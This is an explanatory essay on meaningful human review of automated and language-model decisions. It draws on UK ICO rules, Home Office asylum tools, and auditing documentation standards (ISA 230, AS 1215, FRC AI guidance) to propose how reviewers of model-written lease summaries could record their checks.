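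The tagging tool is harder for the Home Office to defend. According to Privacy International, it calculates a "harm score" that determines the minimum time a person has to wear an ankle tag. Officials appear to do little more than enter information and check whether that time has passed. If so, they would probably fail the test, since the ICO doesn't accept data entry as meaningful involvement.

Asylum caseworkers have the authority to decide a claim, so the fifth condition matters most for them. If they read only the summary instead of the whole transcript, they can't take account of relevant facts that the model left out.

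The EU's AI Act doesn't bind the Home Office, but its rules on high-risk systems cover many uses in migration and asylum. Article 14 is mainly about what overseers are able to do, such as override the output, whereas the ICO also looks at what they did in each case. A manager who could have overridden every red label but only glanced at them would have the power that Article 14 requires and still fail the UK test. Article 14 doesn't apply to these uses until 2 December 2027, but the EU's data protection law already restricts solely automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects that restriction with an €825 million fine for Uber.

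### What a written reason proves under these rules

A written reason is evidence for at most two of the five conditions, and what it says matters more than whether one was written. If an official accepts a recommendation to prepare someone's removal and writes "Recommendation appropriate", she has only asserted that the recommendation is right. "Appeal dismissed 3 March, no later application on file" is much better evidence that somebody consulted the file, unless the recommendation supplied those facts. Neither note shows that she was free to refuse.

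Thoughtful reasons for rejections don't show that people considered the cases they accepted. To get evidence about acceptances, the Home Office could ask officials for the same information after either choice, such as the document that settled the matter and its date. Answering would take about as long either way, so it wouldn't push a doubtful official towards accepting. Some officials would still paste in the same document every time, and whether the requirement improves decisions depends on who will read the answers and what they expect.

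Written reasons in asylum cases may soon be weaker evidence that a caseworker considered the claim. In December 2025, Norris told Parliament that the Home Office was working on an assistant to help caseworkers draft decision letters (*Asylum*, 2025). He stressed that it would not make the decision. But writing her own account of a claim makes a caseworker think about it, as Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues about summaries. If software drafts both the summary and the letter, the letter could discuss the interview in detail even if the caseworker never opened the transcript. A short note in her own words, saved before she sees the draft, would be better evidence that she had considered the claim.

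## Audit files that an outsider must be able to follow

The ICO wants organisations to record how a person took part in a decision, but it doesn't say what a good note should contain. Financial auditors have long had detailed rules on this. An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. The auditor's notes, called *working papers*, go into an audit file, which is the main evidence that the checks took place. Regulators wrote these rules for checks on accounts, but a letting agency could hold its reviewers' notes on a language model's output to the same standard.

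### The outsider test

The UK version of the international rule is *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), or ISA 230, from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK. The American equivalent is *AS 1215*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies.

Both standards require that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job be able to understand from the file what work the team did, what evidence it obtained and what conclusions it reached. This auditor is assumed to know auditing and the client's industry, so the file needn't explain accounting basics. But the auditor can't use anything the team remembers but didn't write down.

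Under both standards, a spoken explanation can clarify a file but can't replace one. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, if it later emerges that the file doesn't show that someone carried out a check, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that it happened, and her word alone isn't enough. According to the explanation that accompanies the standard, an auditor who initials the steps of an audit plan should also have working papers to support those initials.

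Auditors must record which items they tested. In one of ISA 230's examples, an auditor samples shipping reports by selecting every 125th one, starting with number 12345. Anyone who read that in the file could pull the same reports. The file must also record who did the work and when they finished it, and who reviewed it and when. A supervisor needn't sign every page, but under ISA 230 the file has to show which work she reviewed. Under AS 1215, the file should also include copies of significant contracts or extracts from them.

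ISA 230 also requires auditors to record how they dealt with any information that conflicts with their conclusion on a significant matter. AS 1215 requires them to keep the information itself, and a team member who disagrees with the conclusion should put the disagreement on file. A review form could include a similar question, such as "What in the lease counted against your decision?"

### A lease note that would pass

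The note "Clear and accurate, approved" would fail the outsider test. To write a note that passed, the reviewer would have had to open the lease, and would probably have reached a different verdict. The details below are invented.

| Part of the note | Entry | How an outsider could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Summary 0417, version 2, flat at 8 Mill Lane | Find the exact text she reviewed |
| Source checked | Signed lease of 3 March 2025, clauses 3, 6 and 14.2 (copy of 14.2 attached) | Open the same clauses |
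| What she compared | Rent, deposit and notice period. Did not check repairs or penalties | See how far the check went |
| Discrepancy | Summary says 60 days' notice, clause 14.2 says 30. Rent and deposit agree | Confirm or refute it |
| Decision | Rejected, correct the notice period before sending | Judge whether it follows from the discrepancy |
| Reviewer and date | R. Shah, 9 June 2026, 10.40 | Ask the right person, and check that the review came before the summary went out |
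| Second reviewer | L. Ortiz, 10 June 2026, reread clause 14.2 only | Know what the second signature covers |

The note "Rejected, clause 14.2 says 30 days" already gave a grounded reason. The longer note also shows what the reviewer didn't check, and its format works for approvals too. An approval such as "Rent, deposit and notice period agree with clauses 3, 6 and 14.2" doesn't prove that the whole summary is right, but a colleague can check it against those clauses.

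Both standards require only that an outsider be able to understand the check, not repeat it. But the note identifies the item and the source, so a colleague could repeat this check in a few minutes.

If a colleague repeats a single check and gets the same result, that is weak evidence that the first reviewer did the check. Suppose 12 in every 100 summaries have an error in the rent, deposit or notice period. A reviewer who approves them all without looking, and writes each time that the three figures agree with the lease, will be right 88 times in 100, so a colleague who repeats one of her checks will probably confirm her note. If he repeated 100 of her checks, he would find about 12 errors. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct summaries, he would find only about three errors in 100 of her approvals. An agency should therefore repeat a batch of each reviewer's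 checks.

### Inspections and altered files

Regulators' inspectors judge audits largely from the file. *In the Arena*, a January 2026 speech by George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, describes the process. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because of their risk, then read working papers on the more complex or error-prone parts. They reviewed portions of 803 audits in 2024 and, according to the PCAOB's *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, more than 880 in 2025. Random selection means auditors can't be sure which files inspectors will read, but they know in advance that they may have to explain themselves. This resembles one of the conditions under which accountability seems to improve judgement.

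Inspectors arrive after the audit is over, and an auditor who skipped a check may be tempted to record it as done before they come. The standards therefore limit later changes to the audit file.

| | ISA 230 in the UK | AS 1215 in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the file after the audit report | 60 days | 14 days |
| Deletions after that | None during the retention period | None during the retention period |
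| Usual retention period | At least five years | Seven years |
| Later additions | Must state the reason, who made and reviewed them, and when | Must state the reason, who prepared them, and when |

The American limit used to be 45 days, according to the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. In the UK, auditors can use the 60 days to sort and cross-reference papers or write up evidence they had already obtained and discussed, but not to carry out new checks. Some firms struggle even with these routine rules. *Audit file assembly* (2024) reports weaknesses that ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, found on its monitoring visits.

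Other auditors have falsified their files. The CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) reported that the PCAOB issued an alert in April 2016 about people improperly altering files in connection with its inspections and investigations. That December, the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million. The firm had issued materially false audit reports, and its staff had altered working papers to hide the problems from inspectors.

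In July 2022 KPMG's UK firm was fined £14.4 million for giving Financial Reporting Council inspectors false and misleading information about two audits, including one of the construction company Carillion. During the Carillion inspection, staff created minutes of earlier meetings and presented them as records made when those meetings took place. The fine was reduced from £20 million because the firm had cooperated and admitted misconduct.

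An inspector can follow such minutes but can't rerun the meeting to check their accuracy. A reliable record of when someone created the document would reveal the deception. Similarly, a lease reviewer who heard that her manager planned to inspect her notes could spend an evening filling in 40 blank boxes with correct clause numbers and dating them to the previous month. A colleague who repeated the checks would confirm all 40, but a log would show that the reviewer had written them in one sitting.

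A log can't show that a note is true, however. If a reviewer writes "notice period agrees with clause 14.2" as she approves the summary, but the two don't agree, the timestamp will be accurate and only someone who opens the lease will discover the error. The agency therefore needs both the log and checks against the source documents. Its software should set the time automatically, keep every earlier version of a note and prevent reviewers from editing the log.

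Even an honest note is less useful if it is written after the work, because it is likely to be less accurate than one written at the time (ISA 230).

### Audit regulators on generated work

In June 2025, the FRC published its first guidance on AI in auditing, *AI in audit*. The guidance distinguishes what a firm can record centrally from what belongs on the file of each audit. Centrally, the firm explains how it developed and tested a tool and how it trains staff, including on automation bias. On the file, the team typically records what the tool does and why it was suitable, which version they used, what data or prompts they entered and how they used the output.

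The FRC says auditors may need to record less about the tool if they check all of a model's research against the sources it cites. This is sensible, because their evidence then comes from the sources. But the record of the check then matters more, since a reader has less information for judging the tool.

The guidance leaves two gaps that would matter to a letting agency. A team that runs a tool several times can decide whether to record each run or only the last. If a reviewer generated three summaries of a lease and kept the one she liked, a record of only the last run would not show any disagreement between them. The team also may not have to mention tools that don't perform audit checks, such as those that draft working papers. An outsider might then read a detailed paper without learning that a model drafted it, and model-written notes are weaker evidence that a person did the work.

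The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) says reviewers should assess whether an output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know about the company. They may also need to form an independent view, for example by reading the document behind a summary or making their own list of the risks.

In one of its examples, a hypothetical firm uses a language model to summarise board minutes. The model must cite the passage behind each statement, and the auditor must still read the minutes. She studies the cited passages more closely if the summary conflicts with her understanding of the company or affects her assessment of its risks. The audit file records that she used the model to focus her review and how its output influenced her further work and conclusions.

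The firm tolerates more errors from this tool because auditors must also read the minutes. If they skim the minutes because they already have a summary, the firm loses the safeguard that justified its tolerance. Staff receive training on automation bias, which may help a little, as it did for Skitka's students. But the example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how many errors auditors would catch.

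In another example, a tool selects contracts that are more likely to have misstated revenue. Auditors test those contracts, but nobody reviews the tool's classifications one by one. The model refers a contract to a person if it is unsure, so a risky contract that it confidently classifies as low risk may never reach anyone. The file lists the selected contracts, their signs of risk and the auditors' tests. As with IPIC, the record is fuller for one outcome, in this case selection. The firm relies partly on testing the tool beforehand, and tells auditors to watch for signs that it has missed risky contracts. An agency that used a model to choose which summaries needed review could also check a random sample of the rest.

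The FRC also warns that auditors can misuse a correct output. If a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts, an auditor might mistake its output for a summary of the whole contracts and miss other obligations.

American regulators have given less detail. According to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI*, PCAOB staff said in 2024 that supervisors should review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other. In his 2026 speech, Botic warned that auditors who rely too heavily on AI could miss critical problems. In *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, a PCAOB board member questioned how new auditors would learn to review AI's work if they had never done the basic checks themselves. Both gave personal views. The PCAOB has since asked for comments on its priorities, including possible changes to its standards because of AI, according to Mondaq's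 *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting*.

Even the older audit rules are more precise about human review than much of the research on language models. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that the literature often calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule it. An audit file must show who reviewed the work and on what evidence. It doesn't necessarily show the reviewer's authority, because a junior auditor can sign a working paper without having the power to overrule anything.

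### Preliminary judgements

The outsider test shows whether someone can follow a reason, but it can't show whether that reason drove the decision. The reviewer who disliked a summary's tone and only then looked for a fault could write the same note as R. Shah. Likewise, an auditor could decide early that a client's estimate was reasonable and then gather evidence to support that conclusion.

Early notes might show what influenced a reviewer, but ISA 230 lets auditors leave out notes that reflect "incomplete or preliminary thinking". Keeping every note would make files much longer, and auditors might stop writing down their doubts if they knew an inspector would read them. Still, a lease reviewer's note of her first impression may be the best available evidence of why she decided as she did.

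*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-assessment system that keeps this kind of record. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The system then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, the AI's evaluation includes a justification, extracts from the document and links to the relevant rules. Reviewers can mark mistakes in the AI's reasoning and explain their objections, and the system logs what they do.

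If a lease reviewer entered "30 days" from the lease, saw that the AI had accepted 60 and then approved the summary, the log would show that she had changed her mind, whereas an ordinary audit file might contain only her final view. But the log wouldn't show why she changed her mind or whether she had read the lease carefully. Reviewers may rush their own answers if they know they will see the AI's next.

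Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the system by simulating the review of one research paper. They didn't test it on reviewers, and they reported no measurements of accuracy, time or over-reliance. The best evidence for its order of steps therefore comes from other studies, such as the experiment on meals, in which designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it.

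Another feature, the extracts, could work against the first. According to Zhang and colleagues, the extracts let reviewers verify the AI's claims without redoing the whole evaluation. But the AI chooses the extracts, and a reviewer who reads only those may miss a clause the AI overlooked. The system is supposed to link its claims to verified sources, which should prevent invented quotations like those that convinced Wen and colleagues' evaluators. However, a genuine quotation can still be misleading out of context.

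### The cost of a fuller note

If a note like R. Shah's takes three minutes longer than "Clear and accurate, approved", a reviewer who checks 20 summaries a day will spend an extra hour on notes. ISA 230 accepts that it isn't practical for auditors to document everything they consider, and the FRC's 2025 guidance warns that excessive documentation takes time away from work that would improve the audit more. Inspectors can add to the burden. The PCAOB's *AI and the Pursuit of Audit Quality* imagines a firm that uses AI to test every entry in a company's books instead of a sample. Without clear standards, inspectors might respond by demanding unreasonable detail about the model.

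An agency could save reviewers time by having software fill in the summary's version, the reviewer's name and the time. The reviewer would enter only the clauses she opened, what she compared, any discrepancy and her decision. The software shouldn't fill in the clauses, even if the model has cited the right ones, because the entry would no longer be evidence that she had found them herself.
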